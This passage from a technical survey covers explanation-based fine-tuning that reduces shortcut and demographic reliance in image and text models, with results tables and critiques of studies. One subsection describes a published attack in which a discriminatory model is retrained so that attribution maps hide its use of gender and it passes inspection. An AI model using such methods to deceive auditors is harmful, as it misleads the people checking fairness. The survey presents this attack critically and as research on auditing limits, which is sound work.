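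| Objective | ViT-B | DeiT-B |
|---|---|---|
| Before the repair | 81.5 / 16.0 / 35.1 | 80.8 / 12.9 / 31.4 |
| All three terms | 80.3 / 24.1 / 42.2 | 80.5 / 17.2 / 35.9 |
| No confidence term | 77.8 / 17.9 / 37.6 | 81.0 / 15.5 / 36.1 |
| No background term | 81.5 / 19.1 / 39.7 | 81.0 / 13.2 / 33.0 |
| No foreground term | 80.2 / 24.1 / 41.8 | 80.3 / 17.9 / 35.8 |
| True labels in place of predicted ones | 81.7 / 21.5 / 40.3 | 80.7 / 17.2 / 35.6 |

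Without the confidence term, ViT-B lost 3.7 points on ImageNet and most of its gain on ImageNet-A, while DeiT-B lost nothing on ImageNet. The very small learning rate probably limited the damage. The background term accounts for most of the improvement and most of the loss of accuracy on ordinary images. Removing the foreground term made little difference on these three test sets, though ViT-B lost most of its gain on ImageNet-R.

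The confidence term discourages the model from changing its predictions but doesn't prevent it. With two classes, the loss is 0.11 when the model gives the predicted class a probability of 0.9, and 0.69 when the classes are tied. To switch classes, the model has to pass through the tie, where the loss is highest. After a switch, the term reinforces the new class, and it reinforces wrong predictions as strongly as right ones. Using the true label instead of the predicted class avoids this. It kept more of ViT-B's accuracy on ImageNet, but the gains on the harder images were smaller.

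A stricter term could penalise any departure from the original model's outputs. The engineer should apply it only to images that the original model classifies correctly, because preserving its errors would also preserve the fault. Take the earlier model with output w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and pretrained weights (1, 3), where x₂ is the shortcut. Its output on (1, 1) is 4, which is correct. Holding that output fixed requires w₁ + w₂ = 4, and a penalty on w₂ can still move the weights to (4, 0). Its output on (1, −1) is −2, which is wrong. Holding that output fixed as well requires w₁ − w₂ = −2, which leaves the original weights (1, 3) as the only solution.

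The learning rate also limits how much the model changes. Chefer and colleagues tried values between 5 × 10⁻⁷ and 5 × 10⁻⁶. They chose the highest one at which accuracy on held-out ImageNet images fell by no more than 2–3% and the confidence loss did not rise. This rule needs no examples from a shifted test set, which engineers often lack. The small loss on ImageNet is partly a result of this rule. The measurement was also rough, because 2–3% of their 414 held-out images is only about 8 to 12 images.

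### Classes absent from the repair data

The repair used images from only half of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. On three base-sized models, top-1 accuracy on ImageNet-A rose by an average of 6.2 points for the classes in the repair data and 6.9 points for the others. On ObjectNet, the gains were 5.6 and 5.7 points, respectively. Since all classes share the transformer's attention layers, a change that reduces the influence of background patches for one class can also reduce it for another. Changing one class's weights in the final layer would not have this effect.

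The drop in performance on ordinary ImageNet images followed no clear pattern. ViT-B lost 2.4 points on the classes absent from the repair data and nothing on the others. The model trained with a different recipe, AugReg, lost 2.6 points on the classes in the repair data and nothing on the absent ones.

Classes with small objects often improved, while classes that depend on context often got worse. Pool tables were among the classes that got worse the most on ImageNet-A. Photographs of pool tables tend to have other objects in front, and the repaired models predicted those objects instead. Treating only the foreground as evidence does not suit every class, but an engineer who changes all the weights applies that rule to every class, including unchecked ones.

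### Layers above a chosen point

Freezing the lower layers protects the features they compute and keeps any stored concept direction valid. The trainable layers above can still combine those features in new ways that a final layer alone cannot. Suppose the frozen layers supply two features, b and c, each equal to +1 or −1, and the right answer is their product. In the training data, a shortcut s always equals that product. If a penalty stops a linear final layer from using s, it predicts no better than chance, because neither b nor c predicts the product by itself. A head with a hidden layer can learn to compute the product. This limit may explain why retraining the last layer helped so little when Pahde and colleagues tried to correct a VGG-16 for stamped text.

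A split leaves more layers to train in some architectures than in others. Dreyer and colleagues use RR-ClArC, their concept-direction penalty, to train everything above the last convolutional layer. That is three dense layers in a standard VGG-16 but only one in ResNet-18 and EfficientNet-B0, which may partly explain why the VGG-16 networks kept their accuracy on clean images better than the other two. An engineer could split ResNet-18 at a lower layer to train more of the network, but would then have to estimate the concept direction at a layer where the artefact may be harder to isolate.

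### The final layer alone

The final layer has few weights, so training it is fast and needs little data. If the engineer has data in which the shortcut no longer predicts the label, retraining this layer without an explanation term may be enough. But when Salman and colleagues trained only the last layer on such data, the model kept some of its inherited sensitivity to yellow squares.

CLIP's image encoder and text encoder each end in a projection that maps the encoder's output into a shared space. To classify an image, CLIP compares it with prompts such as "a photo of a waterbird" and chooses the closest. In *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Multi-modal Models during Fine-tuning*, Yang, Nushi and colleagues (2023) froze both encoders and trained only the projections. They report that in preliminary experiments this gave better average and worst-group accuracy than training the encoders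 too, but they give no figures.

One way to find shortcuts is to run an object detector on the images and compare CLIP's accuracy on images with and without each detected object. For example, CLIP with a ResNet-50 image encoder recognised only 30.8% of the baby pacifiers in ImageNet's validation images when no baby was present, but all of them when one was. A person then has to judge whether the object is a shortcut or part of what defines the class.

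Their correction adds contrastive losses, which pull the representations of similar examples together and push others apart. For example i and another member p of its group, the loss is

−log [ exp(sᵢₚ) / Σⱼ exp(sᵢⱼ) ],

where sᵢⱼ is a scaled similarity and j runs over both i's own group and the others. Two of the losses group images and prompts by class. A third also uses the shortcut. For instance, it pulls images of waterbirds on water together and pushes them away from waterbirds on land and from all landbirds. This third loss can act on images, which requires a background label for each one, or on prompts that name the background.

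None of these losses is computed from an explanation. Yang and colleagues used Grad-CAM maps only to measure the result. Their score compares the map for the correct class with the best-matching map for any other class, based on how well each matches a box around the bird. A score of 0.5 means both maps match the box equally well. The table shows average and worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds in per cent, followed by the map score for the worst group.

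| Training | ResNet-50 | ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|
| None (pretrained CLIP) | 90.8 / 44.9 / 0.48 | 88.5 / 34.0 / 0.55 |
| Ordinary classification loss | 93.5 / 54.4 / 0.14 | 96.8 / 58.1 / 0.68 |
| CLIP's own loss | 81.3 / 77.1 / 0.13 | 97.2 / 89.7 / 0.70 |
| Added losses, shortcut term on prompts | 84.7 / 77.5 / 0.50 | 97.1 / 89.7 / 0.71 |
| Added losses, shortcut term on images | 83.2 / 77.5 / 0.59 | 96.9 / 90.5 / 0.71 |

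In the ViT version, worst-group accuracy rose from 34% to about 90% even though the encoder was frozen. The encoder's features must therefore already have separated birds from backgrounds well enough for a new projection to use the birds. A network pretrained on fewer or less varied images may not have such features.

The added losses contributed little to accuracy. CLIP's own loss alone gave almost the same worst-group accuracy, probably helped by the 240 training birds that appeared on the unusual background. The ResNet-50 map score changed most, rising from 0.13 to as much as 0.59. The ViT version matched the average accuracy of ordinary classification training, as Yang and colleagues say their method does, but the ResNet-50 version was about nine points lower.

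They also chose when to stop each run by its worst-group accuracy on validation data, so even the version that acts on prompts needed some images with background labels. That version also relies on CLIP connecting the shortcut's name with its appearance, which is likely for water or babies but less so for a specialised medical artefact.

### Adding a concept layer

An engineer can replace the final layer with one that takes named concepts as inputs, instead of correcting the existing layer. A concept bottleneck model first predicts concepts such as wing shape and eye colour, then predicts the class from those concepts alone. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) trained such networks on images with concept labels. It argues that probing an ordinary network is not a substitute because, even if a probe can read a concept from the activations, it is unclear how to change the activations so that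 only that concept changes.

Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022), in *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, avoid this problem by training a new classifier that sees only the concept scores. They freeze a pretrained network and take its activations f(x) just below the output. For each concept, they estimate a direction cᵢ with a linear SVM, using 50 pairs of images with and without the concept. The images can come from a different dataset. The score for concept i is

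f(x) · cᵢ / ‖cᵢ‖².

They then train a linear classifier to predict the classes from the scores, with a penalty that pushes many of its weights to zero. If a concept has no labelled images and the network is CLIP, the text encoder's output for the concept's name can serve as the direction.

A person corrects the model by changing the classifier's weights directly. Suppose the class "table" has weights of 3 for "dog", 1 for "legs" and 2 for "wood". The weight for "dog" is high because every table in the training images had a dog beside it. Pruning sets that weight to 0. The total then drops from 6 to 3, which puts tables at a disadvantage against other classes, so a second step doubles the remaining weights to 2 and 4. Because the classifier's weights are the explanation, and editing them changes the predictions immediately, this correction needs no explanation loss, training or data.

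Yuksekgonul and colleagues tested this in 10 scenarios in which an object appeared with a class in the training images but not in the test images. Pruning the known shortcut raised average accuracy from 65.6% to 68.6%, and rescaling the remaining weights raised it to 75.0%. Fine-tuning on images from the test setting reached 85.9%.

Thirty volunteers also edited models without being told what the shortcut was. For each of nine models, they saw the ten concepts with the largest positive weights for one class and removed those that made little sense. They took about 34 seconds per model, and accuracy on that class rose from 62.0% to 71.9%. Removing the same number of concepts at random lowered it to 60.4%. The figures cover only the edited class, so they do not show whether accuracy on other classes fell. The volunteers were machine-learning practitioners and researchers, who may be better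 than most users at choosing concepts to remove.

A classifier that uses only named concepts can lose accuracy. On CIFAR-100, accuracy fell from 70.1% to 52.0% with a bottleneck of 170 general visual concepts. Yuksekgonul and colleagues describe this as the only dataset without comparable performance, but accuracy on CIFAR-10 also fell from 88.8% to 77.7%, and AUC on one set of skin lesions fell from 0.821 to 0.736. A hybrid version recovers most of the loss by adding a second linear classifier on the original activations, but that classifier can still use the shortcut because it bypasses the concept layer. In the 10 scenarios, pruning and rescaling improved the hybrid by 5.8 points and the version without the second classifier by 9.3. *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025) describes the same trade-off between accuracy and faithfulness to the concepts.

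### Concept scores that measure something else

An edit works only if each score measures the concept it is named after. Suppose the images used to define "furniture" often included dogs, so that the "furniture" score is a + 0.5s, where a measures furniture and s measures dogs. After pruning "dog", the model still responds to dogs through the "furniture" score, with half the weight it gives that score.

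*On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues, 2026) shows that high accuracy does not rule this out. On CIFAR-100, classifiers that used random directions were almost as accurate as those that used the same number of real concepts. The reason is the same as in the example with a + s and a + 2s. If the activations vary in only m independent directions, m random mixtures are generally enough to reconstruct them, and the classifier can then do whatever the original final layer did, regardless of what the concepts are named.

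They measured the problem on synthetic images of coloured, textured shapes, for which they knew the true concepts. When they learned the directions from very different images, the scores identified concepts with 98% accuracy on those images but 77% on the task's images. The trained classifier still reached 100% on the task because it had learned to compensate. When they replaced it with the correct rule for deriving the class from the concepts, accuracy fell to 21%.

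Labels from another model can cause the same failure. With concept labels from Grounding DINO, an object detector, the trained classifier again solved the task, but the correct rule reached only 4%, barely above the 2.8% expected from guessing. Randomly flipping a quarter of the correct labels did little harm, because random errors average out in training. Consistent errors, such as labelling every patch of water as a boat, become part of the direction.

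Schmalwasser and colleagues also offer a way to check the directions without concept labels for the task. The engineer trains a simple classifier to tell the activations of the concept images from those of the task images. The easier the two sets are to tell apart, the less the engineer should trust the directions. In the synthetic tests, this measure correlated above 0.9 with the actual loss of concept accuracy.

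Another approach starts from the network's own features. *Concepts from Representations* (2026) extracts concepts from the frozen network's activations and uses a multimodal language model to summarise and score them. This could uncover features that nobody would have listed, including unsuspected shortcuts, but anyone who prunes them relies on the language model's descriptions being correct.

### Adding low-rank matrices

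LoRA also leaves the original weights fixed, but it can change features deep inside the network. It replaces a weight matrix W with W + AB, where A and B are small trainable matrices. The number of columns in A, called the rank, limits how complex the change can be. For a 768 × 768 matrix and a rank of 16, the engineer trains 24,576 numbers instead of 589,824. Removing AB restores the original model.

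Even a rank of 1 can express a useful repair. To remove a direction v of length 1 from a layer's output, the engineer replaces W with

W − v(vᵀW).

The second term is a column multiplied by a row, so it has rank 1. Repairs that involve many directions need a higher rank. *Collaborative Low-Rank Adaptation for Pre-Trained Vision Transformers* (2025) reports that small ranks often give unsatisfactory results and warns that methods with many more trainable parameters may overfit. Overfitting is a particular concern when the repair data is only a few annotated images.

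Recent work uses LoRA to protect what a model already does. *Uniformity First* (2025), which adapts CLIP to corrupted images, adds LoRA to the attention layers because naively updating the whole image encoder makes the model forget much of what it has learned. *Selective LoRA for Visual Tokens and Attention Heads* (Luo, Logeswaran and colleagues, 2025) applies the update only to image tokens, and only in attention heads that a quick test identifies as influential. The model's computation is therefore unchanged when the input contains no image, whereas a loss term that preserves predictions can only encourage them to stay the same on the training examples.

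Other studies use small updates to reduce reliance on shortcuts, but without an explanation in the loss. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) uses LoRA and ordinary supervised training to fine-tune two visual question-answering models, with 7 and 11 billion parameters, on examples of spurious correlations. *Debiased Prompt Tuning in Vision-Language Model without Annotations* (2025) tunes the prompt of an image-text model. It uses the model itself to infer which images contain a shortcut, then reweights the training examples accordingly. The method works only for shortcuts that the model can recognise and a person can describe in words.

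An explanation penalty could train LoRA matrices like any other weights, since it only has to be differentiable with respect to them. LoRA would save memory on the weight updates, but a gradient-based penalty would still require differentiating twice through the network. With a concept-direction penalty, the matrices would have to go above the layer where the engineer measured the direction, since the layers below it have to stay fixed.

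## Reducing dependence on demographic attributes

A model shows demographic dependence when its output depends on a group attribute, such as gender, religion or ethnicity, or on a proxy for one. For example, a classifier might flag a harmless sentence because it contains the word "Muslim". This is the same kind of fault as responding to a band-aid in an image, but the mistakes affect one group of people more than others.

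### Identity terms in hate-speech classifiers

In *Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers with Post-hoc Explanation*, Kennedy, Jin and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned BERT, a pretrained language model, to recognise hate speech. They used posts from Gab, a social network with a high rate of hate speech, and sentences from Stormfront, a white-supremacist forum. Of the 24,353 Gab posts in the training set, 2,027 were hateful. People on such sites often name a group in order to attack it, so the name alone helps predict the label. Kennedy and colleagues trained a simple linear classifier on the Gab posts and picked 25 group terms from its most heavily weighted words, including "muslim", "gay", "black" and "women". They used 10 of these terms for Stormfront.

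Their attribution method, sampling and occlusion (SOC), measures what a word contributes regardless of its neighbours. It replaces the words around the chosen word w with alternatives drawn from a language model, then compares the classifier's score with and without w:

φ(w) = E[s(x) − s(x∖w)].

Here s is the score for "hate" minus the score for "not hate", x∖w is the text with w masked out, and E is the average over the sampled neighbours. The training objective adds a penalty for every identity term in the text:

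L = L_task + α · Σ φ(w)²,

where α is the explanation weight. Because φ(w) is a difference between ordinary outputs, training does not need to differentiate twice. It still took about four times as long per epoch, since each text has to pass through BERT several times.

The sampling step preserves the classifier's ability to recognise real attacks. Suppose a group term adds nothing to the score among ordinary words but adds 3 next to an insult. Masking the term in a sentence with the insult then lowers the score by 3. Penalising this difference, which Kennedy and colleagues call occlusion, would make the classifier less able to recognise the combination. SOC replaces the insult with sampled words, most of them harmless, so the measured difference is near zero and the penalty barely affects the combination.

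To measure false positives, they collected 12,500 New York Times articles containing the 25 terms, and 5,000 for the Stormfront list. They assumed none of the articles was hate speech, so they counted every flagged article as a false positive. Purohit, Iqbal and Mullick (2021) later repeated the experiments in *Reproducibility Report*, largely with the original code. The table gives F1 on the site's own test data and then the false-positive rate on the articles, both in per cent.

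| Training | Gab, original | Gab, repeated | Stormfront, original | Stormfront, repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 67.9 / 22.2 | 60.1 / 29.5 | 55.4 / 7.7 | 56.5 / 8.1 |
| Identity terms deleted | 63.4 / 10.2 | 57.8 / 15.7 | 54.6 / 7.5 | 55.9 / 6.5 |
| Occlusion penalty, α = 0.1 | 64.1 / 10.6 | 56.5 / 9.8 | 53.8 / 4.6 | 55.2 / 7.4 |
| SOC penalty, α = 0.1 | 69.5 / 16.8 | 64.2 / 25.4 | 55.6 / 6.1 | not reported |
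| SOC penalty, α = 1.0 | 66.7 / 9.9 | not reported | 55.0 / 4.6 | 56.9 / 9.1 |

In the original Gab results, no single setting gave both the best F1 and the fewest false alarms on news articles. With α = 1.0, the penalty cut the false-positive rate on those articles by more than half and lowered F1 by about one point. Deleting the group names cut the rate almost as much but lowered F1 by more than four points. The stronger penalty also reduced precision on Gab from 69.9% to 64.3%. On these averages, false alarms among the 1,214 harmless Gab test posts rose from roughly 107 to 143, even though the classifier had become less sensitive to group names in news articles.

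Two of Purohit and colleagues' conclusions do not match their own figures. They report reproducing the improvements on Stormfront, but their false-positive rate on the news articles rose from 8.1% to 9.1% with the SOC penalty, whereas the original rate fell. They also say they could not confirm that the main advantage of SOC over deleting the terms on Gab is higher recall (the share of hateful posts found), but their recall was 66.2% with SOC and 56.0% with deletion, an advantage about as large as the original nine points. They did not report the Gab setting that had reduced false positives most, and they say they lacked the time to run SOC more often. On a further set of Twitter posts, the SOC penalty raised F1 from 51.6% to 66.4%, but they give no false-positive rate on news articles for those classifiers.

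Both studies applied the penalty while fine-tuning BERT to detect hate speech, so they test whether it can prevent the classifier from depending on demographic attributes, not whether it can repair a classifier that has already been trained.

### Measuring fairness by group

The news-article test pools all 25 terms, so it can show that false alarms became rarer overall, but not for which terms. A classifier could improve for "women" but not for "Muslim" and still get a better total. Comparing groups requires other measures. To see how they differ, suppose a classifier is tested on 100 harmless and 100 hateful comments about each of two groups.

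| Measure | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless comments flagged | 30% | 10% |
| Hateful comments caught | 80% | 60% |
| All comments flagged | 55% | 35% |
| Accuracy | 75% | 75% |

The false-positive gap is the 20-point difference in the first row. Equalised odds requires the groups to match in both of the first two rows, so it also takes into account the hateful comments about group B that the classifier misses. Demographic parity requires the groups to match in the third row, whatever the true labels are. Worst-group accuracy is the lowest figure in the last row. It shows no inequality in this example because the two kinds of error offset each other.

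Worst-group accuracy is still useful alongside the gaps between groups, since a gap can close when results get worse for the better-served group. If accuracies of 90% and 70% become 70% and 70%, the gap disappears although neither group's accuracy has improved.

An engineer can also add a group measure to the training loss. Counts of flagged examples have no useful derivatives, so *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) replaces them with average predicted probabilities. This kind of penalty constrains the model's outputs directly and doesn't require explanations of its predictions.

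### Toxicity scores and captions

Liu and Avci (2019) penalised attributions to identity terms before Kennedy and colleagues did. In *Incorporating Priors with Feature Attribution on Text Classification*, they trained a small convolutional network to recognise toxic comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages, computing attributions with integrated gradients and setting the target for identity terms to zero. A network trained without the penalty gave "I am gay" a toxicity probability of 0.915 and "I am straight" 0.085. A network trained from scratch with the penalty gave them 0.141 and 0.144.

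They also tested the penalty as a way to correct an already trained classifier, fine-tuning it for two epochs. They used template sentences such as "Being [identity] is wonderful", filled with different identity terms, and added up the absolute differences between each term's false-positive rate and the overall rate. Fine-tuning lowered this total from 2.77 to 0.00, and the corresponding total for false negatives from 3.51 to 0.19.

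The repair worked less well on real comments containing identity terms. False alarms fell from 1.1% to 0.7% of these comments, but missed toxic comments rose from 5.7% to 6.4%, and F1 fell from 0.692 to 0.660. The network trained with the penalty from the start did not lose F1, so Liu and Avci's claim of fairness without a loss of performance fits that network better than the repaired one.

The templates also make the test easy to pass. Two sentences made from the same template differ only in the identity term, so any model that ignores the listed terms scores zero. Liu and Avci got zero by replacing every identity term with the same token, although the classifier then performed worse on real comments.

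Gender in image captions raises a different problem, because the caption may properly mention it. The fault lies in guessing a person's gender from a kitchen or a snowboard instead of from the person. Burns, Hendricks and colleagues (2018), in *Women also Snowboard*, started from a captioning network pretrained on the MS COCO photographs and fine-tuned it with two extra losses. For the first, they covered the person with the picture's average colour and penalised

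|P("woman") − P("man")|,

so that the surroundings alone would favour neither word. The second loss acts on the uncovered picture. If the annotators wrote "woman", it is P("man") / P("woman"). The network can keep this ratio low and still put a high probability on "person".

These losses change the input, as the perturbation training of Heo and colleagues does, rather than penalising an attribution map. Burns and colleagues used maps only to check the result. The table shows the percentage of captions that referred to the person in each way. "Right" means that the caption agreed with the annotators' descriptions, not with anything the people in the photographs said about themselves.

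| Fine-tuning | Women: right / wrong / neutral | Men: right / wrong / neutral |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 46.3 / 34.1 / 19.6 | 75.1 / 4.2 / 20.7 |
| With both losses | 57.4 / 13.0 / 29.6 | 59.0 / 4.6 / 36.4 |

The captions misgendered far fewer women, and the outcomes for women and men became much more alike, partly because captions of men used "man" less often and neutral words more often. Balancing the number of women and men in the training data without the extra losses barely helped, and the captions still misgendered 33.8% of women.

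The attribution maps improved less than the captions. The highest point of the Grad-CAM map for "man" fell on the person in 45.2% of cases, compared with 34.3% after ordinary fine-tuning. When Burns and colleagues covered the person in test pictures, the corrected network still generated "man" about twice as often as "woman". It evidently still relied on the surroundings or on the higher frequency of men in its training data.

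### When a stand-in replaces the group term

A penalty on identity terms can drive their attribution to zero without removing the inequality. Suppose a comment classifier computes

score = h + w₁g + w₂s,

where h is 1 if the comment contains an insult, g is 1 if it contains "Muslim" and s is 1 if it contains "mosque". It flags any comment with a score above 0.5. All harmless comments about Muslims contain "Muslim", and 90% of them also contain "mosque". Of the harmless comments on other subjects, none contain "Muslim" and 10% contain "mosque".

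| Classifier | w₁ | w₂ | False positives, comments about Muslims | False positives, other comments | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.6 | 0.6 | 100% | 10% | 90 points |
| "Muslim" penalised | 0 | 1 | 90% | 10% | 80 points |
| Both words penalised | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% | 0 points |

In the second row, the attribution to "Muslim" is exactly zero, but the weight has moved to "mosque" because the task loss still rewards anything that predicts the training labels. A template test would not detect this, since "I am a Muslim" and "I am a baker" now get the same score.

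How far this happens in a real network depends on how the network represents related words. In the Gab classifier of Kennedy and colleagues, "mosques" was the fourth most important word before the correction, although it was not on the list of penalised words. After the correction it had dropped 260 places, while "muslim", which was on the list, had dropped 1,855. The penalty also affected the stand-in, but more weakly. Stand-ins also occur in images, such as the collars that were evidence of a man in a suit in the hair-colour networks Dreyer and colleagues corrected.

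### Low attribution with persistent unfairness

Dimanov, Bhatt and colleagues (2020), in *You Shouldn't Trust Me*, turned this weakness into an attack. They imagine someone who wants a discriminatory model to pass an inspection that relies on attributions. The attacker starts with a trained network and runs 100 further training steps with the objective

L′ = L + (α/n) · Σᵢ |∂L/∂xᵢⱼ|,

where xᵢⱼ is the sensitive attribute j, such as gender, of person i, and n is the number of people. Apart from the attacker's motive, this is a repair with an input-gradient penalty.

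They tested the attack on small networks and four tables of personal data, including census incomes, bank records and data on criminal defendants. In the census data, integrated gradients ranked gender among the five most important features for about 4,500 people before the attack and about five people after it. Five other attribution methods also ranked gender much lower, although the attack had penalised only a gradient.

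Dimanov and colleagues found no consistent change in fairness across ten combinations of dataset and attribute, using six group measures that included demographic parity and equalised odds. Some networks became fairer, some became less fair, and some hardly changed.

One possible reason is that other features stood in for the attribute, as marital status can for gender when the record says "husband" or "wife". But the networks also seem to have kept using the attribute itself, since they were more accurate than networks trained with it held constant, which could not use it. A sensitive attribute often has only two values, and the function may be flat at both but steep between them, as in the earlier tanh example. Dimanov and colleagues favour this explanation. It is harder to reconcile with the low rankings from integrated gradients, which should detect the steep slope, although a low ranking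 only means that other features contributed more.

The attack was also more noticeable than they suggest. Test accuracy fell by 2 to 6 points on average, and 7% to 19% of predictions changed. Their penalty is easier to satisfy than the one Ross and colleagues used because it applies to the gradient of the loss, which, like the gradient of a plain probability, is almost zero when the network is confident and correct. A better penalty might therefore remove more of the dependence.

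Their other example has five people and a model that ignores age completely. The model classifies the four older people correctly and wrongly rejects the only young person, so among those who deserved approval, it approves all of the older people and none of the young. Penalizing the use of age couldn't fix this, because the model already ignores it. An example with one young person only shows that this is possible, but the same can happen with any number. Error rates depend on the people being classified as well as on the model's function, so they can differ between groups even when the function doesn't use the attribute.

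The objection means that an attribution map cannot certify fairness. The penalties may still be useful as a repair if the engineer checks the result in some other way. Switching only the attribute and comparing the outputs reveals direct dependence, including cases where the slope is flat. Comparing error rates across groups on real data reveals inequality that comes through stand-ins for the attribute, but does not identify its cause. An explanation can then help the engineer find which stand-in to penalise next.

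### Penalising the representation

Listing every proxy for a demographic attribute is rarely possible, and in images the proxies may not be features that can be listed at all. An alternative is to intervene on the network's internal representation, since the attribute and its proxies can affect the output only if they are encoded there in some form.

Özbulak, Jimenez-del-Toro and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation-Aware Fairness Beyond Output Parity*, do this for networks with a linear final layer, where the score is a sum of contributions wₖzₖ. Here zₖ is the k-th feature in the representation and wₖ is its weight. For each true diagnosis, their method penalises the absolute difference between each group's average contribution from each feature and the average for everyone with that diagnosis.

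An output penalty can miss these differences because they may cancel. If one feature raises a group's average score by 3 relative to another group's and a second feature lowers it by 2.8, the output gap is only 0.2, but the absolute differences in contribution add up to 5.8. At a hospital where the second feature is less common, most of the 3-point gap could return.

They used LoRA to fine-tune DINOv2, a pretrained vision network, to recognise malignant skin lesions and to detect glaucoma in eye scans. The demographic attribute was gender in the first task and race, with three groups, in the second. They combined the attribution penalty with each of three existing output penalties. The penalties were applied during ordinary fine-tuning, so this is again prevention rather than correction. The equalised-odds difference, which measures how far the groups' error rates diverge, fell in all six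 comparisons.

| Task | Output penalty alone | With the attribution penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions, by gender | 5.5 to 6.0 points | 3.7 to 4.2 points |
| Glaucoma, by race | 7.2 to 8.3 points | 6.1 to 7.2 points |

Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on the two classes, changed by at most 0.4 points. These are among the few group-level results for an explanation loss on a modern pretrained network, but the comparison is biased towards the new method. For each approach, Özbulak and colleagues chose the setting and decision threshold that gave the smallest gap on the test data. Each output penalty had five settings and each combination had 25, and the best of 25 attempts will usually beat the best of five even if the extra term does nothing. Their other main measure, which summarises the best available trade-offs between accuracy and fairness, has the same problem, which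 the confidence intervals do not correct. A fair test would use separate data to choose the settings and allow each method the same number of attempts.

Talukdar, Sarwat and Rusert (2026), in *Mitigating Demographic Disparities in Explanation-Human Alignment via Rationale Regularization*, fine-tune RoBERTa, a pretrained language model, on hate speech and use an adversary to remove group information. The adversary is a small network that learns to predict from RoBERTa's representation which group a post is about, while RoBERTa learns to make that prediction fail. A separate added layer learns to predict which words human annotators marked as the reason for the label.

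They measure fairness by the largest difference between groups in how well the model's attributions match the words annotators marked. The combined training reduced this difference substantially, and they found that making predictions fairer did not by itself equalise the explanations. Conversely, explanations that match human judgement equally well for Muslims and for women do not imply equal false-positive rates. Removing group information can also remove useful evidence, and stronger pressure from the adversary lowered F1 somewhat.

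### When the group term is legitimate evidence

All these corrections assume that the attribute should not affect the answer, which is sometimes false. Liu and Avci acknowledge that their classifier ignores an identity term even when the writer uses it as an insult. The assumption is more clearly false for slurs. *Bridging Fairness and Explainability* (2025), a study of bias in hate-speech detection, excludes examples with slurs from its data because a slur can reasonably count as direct evidence of toxicity. Kennedy and colleagues kept slurs off their list of penalised terms, and a racial slur remained the most important word in their Gab classifier after the correction.

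Whether a slur is hateful can depend on who is speaking. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026) examined hate-speech classification by large language models. One of them, GLM, wrongly flagged 10.4% of non-hateful statements about Black people and at most 3.6% of those about any other group. Eight of its 13 false positives about Black people involved slurs that members of the group had reclaimed, and a penalty on the word "black" would have done little to prevent these errors. The benchmark included such examples only for some groups. When the wording was the same for every group, the false-positive gaps shrank towards zero, but differences in missed hate speech remained.

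In medicine, sex can be essential evidence. Suppose a disease linked to the X chromosome affects 2% of men and 0.02% of women, and a symptom is 20 times as common among people with the disease as among people without it. A man with the symptom then has a 29% chance of having the disease, and a woman with it has a 0.4% chance. A model that is not allowed to use sex would give both of them about 17%, which is too low for the man and too high for the woman.

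Accuracy of this kind can still conflict with equalised odds. If a clinic refers patients whose risk is above 10%, the accurate model refers men with the symptom and no women, so it misses every woman who has the disease. The model that ignores sex refers both men and women with the symptom, so it finds the affected women but also makes many unnecessary referrals. An explanation loss can enforce either choice, but the engineer first has to decide whether missed cases or unnecessary referrals matter more.

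## Explanation objectives in the fine-tuning of language models

A penalty on identity terms needs a list of words, but a model that generates text can pick up faults that no word list describes, such as a political slant or a tendency to flatter the user. Researchers who fine-tune such models use "explanation" to mean three things: a reason that the model writes, the training examples that influenced an output, and a direction in the model's activations or weight updates. A written reason is easy to read, but it may not describe how the model reached its answer. Influence scores and directions come from the model's own gradients, activations or weights, but a person has to interpret them.

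### Written explanations as extra targets

Ludan, Meng and colleagues (2023), in *Explanation-based Finetuning Makes Models More Robust to Spurious Cues*, fine-tuned language models to write a short reason before each answer. For example, a model that judges whether a social-media post is offensive first writes what the post implies and then gives its label. The loss is the usual one for predicting each next word of a target text, but the target also includes a reason written by a human annotator. The annotator doesn't need to know which spurious cue the model might otherwise rely on.

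To test the method, they built skewed training sets from four datasets. Each set had 500 examples of one class that contained a chosen cue and 500 of the other that lacked it, so the cue predicted the label perfectly. The cues included above-median length, a first verb in the present tense, a plural first noun, and membership of a cluster of similar texts. In the test data, the cue was no longer correlated with the label. The table gives the percentage accuracy of the largest GPT-3 model (175 billion parameters), and the skewed results are averaged over the cues.

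| Task | Ordinary data: answer only | Ordinary data: reason first | Skewed data: answer only | Skewed data: reason first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the more plausible sentence (ComVE) | 97.0 | 95.6 | 91.9 | 91.7 |
| Checking a factual claim (CREAK) | 84.2 | 85.0 | 69.1 | 79.1 |
| Deciding whether one sentence implies another (e-SNLI) | 91.6 | 89.2 | 71.4 | 84.4 |
| Recognising offensive posts (SBIC) | 79.0 | 75.0 | 67.9 | 70.4 |

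Writing reasons helped most where the ordinary model relied heavily on the cue. On ComVE, where the model had barely used the cues, writing reasons did not help. On SBIC, the length cue remained almost as damaging as before. Accuracy rose only from 50.4% to 53.4% when length predicted the label, and guessing would score about 50%.

Larger models gained more. The smallest GPT-3 model (2.7 billion parameters) gained an average of 1.8 points of accuracy on the skewed data across the tasks and cues. Ludan and colleagues report a gain of 6.9 points for the largest, although the averages in the table imply 6.3. A 13-billion-parameter version achieved 95% of the largest model's gain. The much smaller BART and T5 models relied less on the cues when they wrote reasons, but did not become more accurate.

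On ordinary data, writing reasons lowered the smallest GPT-3 model's score by 13.2 points and the largest model's by 1.75. An engineer with a small model would therefore need to know that the shortcut is strong before using this method. In a test on e-SNLI with the cluster cue, reasons helped even the largest model only when the correlation between cue and label exceeded about 0.8. All these experiments test whether reasons prevent a model from learning the shortcut, because the pretrained models saw the reasons while they were learning the skewed task.

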